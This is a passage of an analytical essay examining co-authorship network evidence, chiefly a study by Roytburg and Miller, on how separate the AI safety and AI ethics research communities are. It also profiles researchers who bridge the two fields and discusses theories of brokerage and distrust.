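### Counting connections in author lists

Roytburg and Miller looked for brokers among people who write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

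Roytburg and Miller also used keywords to classify each paper. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. The other 609 papers were mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They left out anyone with only one paper and linked the remaining 4,564 people to their co-authors.

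Homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people on the same side, was 83.1 percent. It was 73.5 percent for links involving safety researchers and 68.2 percent for links involving ethics researchers. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 crossing the divide. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, only about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed inside one community. Researchers therefore do tend to work with their own side, but the 83.1 percent figure probably exaggerates how strongly.

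One reason is that keywords show which words a paper uses. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "AI regulation", "transparency" and "deepfakes". A study that tests a lending program for racial bias could count as mixed because it uses the word "testing". A proposal to prevent extinction through AI regulation could count as mixed too.

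The mixed authors matter more. They make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51 percent. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled these authors, but their definitions offer a clue. A researcher is pure safety only if all her papers are safety papers, and pure ethics only if all her papers are ethics papers. A pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher can't have written a paper together, because it would have to count as both, so a network of only pure researchers would have 100 percent homophily. The links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller put on one side or the other, perhaps the side with more of their keywords.

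Roytburg and Miller write that over four-fifths of collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be right if 51 percent of the people in the network have used both vocabularies. The four-fifths figure shows that most co-authors lean the same way. The large mixed group doesn't prove harmony, though. If each paper's label were drawn at random in the overall proportions, about 59 percent of people with two papers would be mixed, and more of those with three. The actual share is lower, so researchers do specialise, but far less completely than the quoted claim suggests.

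Some of the measured homophily also comes from the method itself, because the paper that links two people helps decide which side each is on. Suppose that each researcher has written three papers, chose the subject of each by tossing a coin, and is assigned to the side with most of her papers. If two of them wrote one safety paper together and their other papers separately, each has a 75 percent chance of being assigned to the safety side, because she needs only one more safety paper out of two. They have a 62.5 percent chance of being assigned to the same side, although neither prefers one subject to the other.

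Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this gives co-authors unrelated labels and so can't reveal this effect. Shuffling the papers' labels and then working out each author's side again would reveal it. The real figure might still be well above the result of that test, since 83.1 percent is far from 62.5.

### Whether the links depend on a few people

Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. They concluded that exchange between the two communities depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile.

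They also published two comparisons. In the first, the network stays the same but they shuffle the labels "safety" and "ethics". In the second, every author keeps the same number of co-authors but gets them at random. The table gives the percentage of chains that pass through the best-connected authors in each case:

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, shuffled labels | Top 1%, random co-authors | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, random co-authors |
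|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among researchers, the top 1 percent are still on 52.9 percent of the co-authorship chains, compared with 58 percent under the real labels. Only about five percentage points therefore depend on who works on safety and who works on ethics. The rest arises because people with many co-authors lie on the shortest route between almost any two researchers.

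The evidence of fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller stress that the top 1 percent's share falls to zero after they remove 100 authors, but it also falls to zero in both comparisons. This is to be expected, because the 100 best-connected people include the 46 whose share they were measuring. When they removed 200 authors, the top 5 percent's share fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with random co-authors. The abstract of the version they published in 2026 omits an earlier claim that removing a few authors or papers would dramatically increase segregation.

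Another of their tests better supports the idea that a minority connects the two sides. After they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9 percent of the total, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. Links across the divide fell from about 17 percent of all links to about 9 percent, so the removed authors had more than their share of them. Some of this may be because prolific authors have more papers in which a stray keyword could turn up.

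Co-authorship distances also suggest that the two communities are not entirely separate. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each community, and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of a randomly chosen ethics researcher. AI ethics seems to consist of many small groups, some of which have closer ties to machine learning than to each other.

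Roytburg and Miller didn't apply their method to any other pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing. If those fields were just as separate, the divide between safety and ethics would need no special explanation. The code for their method is now public, so someone could run the comparison.

A study by social science doctoral students provides a partial baseline by mapping co-authorship within AI safety alone. It covered 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to one connected network, but a few people held it together. Fewer than a tenth of all authors had worked for more than one institution, compared with over 60 percent of the most central quarter. Most authors who had worked for more than one institution had moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career.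 Even a single community can depend on a few central people, so this dependence doesn't by itself indicate a split.

The students chose their 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners consider the canon, then asked the community to check the list. One reader replied that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers, and that a fuller collection might make universities look less central. Famous papers tend to have famous authors, so the sample probably makes the network look more dependent on a few people than it is.

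### People who work on both sides

Olle Häggström came to the subject from probability theory, which he teaches at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. His 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* is about the dangers of emerging technologies. Because his sympathies are with AI safety, he is a gatekeeper or a representative rather than a liaison. In his essay on the quarrel, he asks safety researchers to take ethics seriously, but he looks for psychological causes only on the ethicists' side, which would give them reason to distrust the essay as mediation.

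At Cambridge, Stephen Cave, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone worked across the divide as a group. Cave directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The Trust is a general research charity that neither community controls, so the group could risk annoying both. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the safety donor Jaan Tallinn co-founded. The group's publications cover the concerns of both communities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the dangers of an AI race, and Cave also wrote *The Whiteness of AI* with Kanta Dihal, on the racial assumptions in pictures of robots.

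Deborah Raji started on the ethics side, where she worked with Joy Buolamwini on audits of commercial face-analysis software and held a Mozilla Foundation fellowship. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, she and Roel Dobbe compared accidents with AI systems already in use against the 2016 list of engineering problems by Dario Amodei and his co-authors. They concluded that the list captures many of the accidents, but that engineers also need to study the organisations around a system to understand why it failed. In Burt's terms, Raji and Dobbe brought a method from one group to a problem the other had defined.

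Raji also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, as did Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Roytburg and Miller cite the report as an example of the divide because they think it largely neglects bias and fairness. Its list of contributors suggests that some of the most visible links between the two communities lie outside conference papers, where Roytburg and Miller's method can't detect them.

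Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained in mathematics and philosophy. She helped write a 2021 DeepMind report on the harms of language models, including discrimination and misinformation, and later proposed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as manipulation and lost trust, weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. If she is right, ethics researchers are already working on existential risk. She also worked with Bálint Gyevnár on the study that identified 59 critical bridging papers.

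Much of the criticism of brokers concerns their proposals, not them personally. Anyone who argues for one broad field, as Kasirzadeh does, has to answer both Yudkowsky, who distrusts a wider meaning of "safety", and Chen, who warned ethicists against the word.

Some people who know both communities widen the gap. Torres published an introductory book on existential risk in 2017, then became one of the field's harshest critics. A former member can describe a community from the inside and persuade its opponents, but the community may stop listening. Tajfel and Turner would expect safety researchers to treat such a person as a traitor. The bitterness of the dispute over TESCREAL fits this, although anyone accused of continuing the work of eugenicists might be bitter, whoever made the accusation.

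### Rewards, distrust and dependence

If Burt is right, researchers with ties to both communities should produce ideas that others value more. A fair test would compare them with researchers who have just as many co-authors but all in one community, since otherwise the result might reflect the number of contacts. The result would also depend on who judged the ideas. Boundary-work theorists would expect each community's reviewers to give lower ratings to work that doesn't look like their own, and would expect officials, who have no boundary to defend, to like such work.

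Brokers may also quarrel with the people they borrow from. Burt describes their creativity as an import-export business, where an ordinary idea in one group becomes a discovery in another. The people who had the idea first may resent this. Nelson's reply to Yudkowsky, that others had worked on safe algorithms all along, resembles this complaint. A safety researcher who brings an idea over from AI ethics can reduce the resentment by citing its source or writing the paper with the people who thought of it.

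Krackhardt's work predicts the most distrust for researchers who have a close-knit group of friends on each side. Those who only write an occasional paper with the other side should be distrusted less. Identity theorists would also expect distrust to rise after each new open letter, when people want to know which side a colleague is on. If the quarrel comes from real disagreement, distrust should depend on a researcher's opinions instead, so someone who openly supports restrictions on model weights should get the same reception whoever her friends are.

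Joint campaigns probably depend more on a few people than joint research does. More than 2,000 authors in Roytburg and Miller's network have used the vocabulary of both fields, so losing a few dozen wouldn't separate the literatures. But if The Future Society's staff had moved to other work, the 2025 campaign might have involved nobody from the 2023 campaign on the EU's AI Act.

Brokers can also prolong the gap. If ministers and foundations value someone as the one person who understands both sides, she loses that advantage once the two sides talk directly. Publication records could show how often such direct contact develops. If a researcher has written separately with a safety colleague and an ethics colleague, and those two later write a paper without her, she has closed part of the gap.
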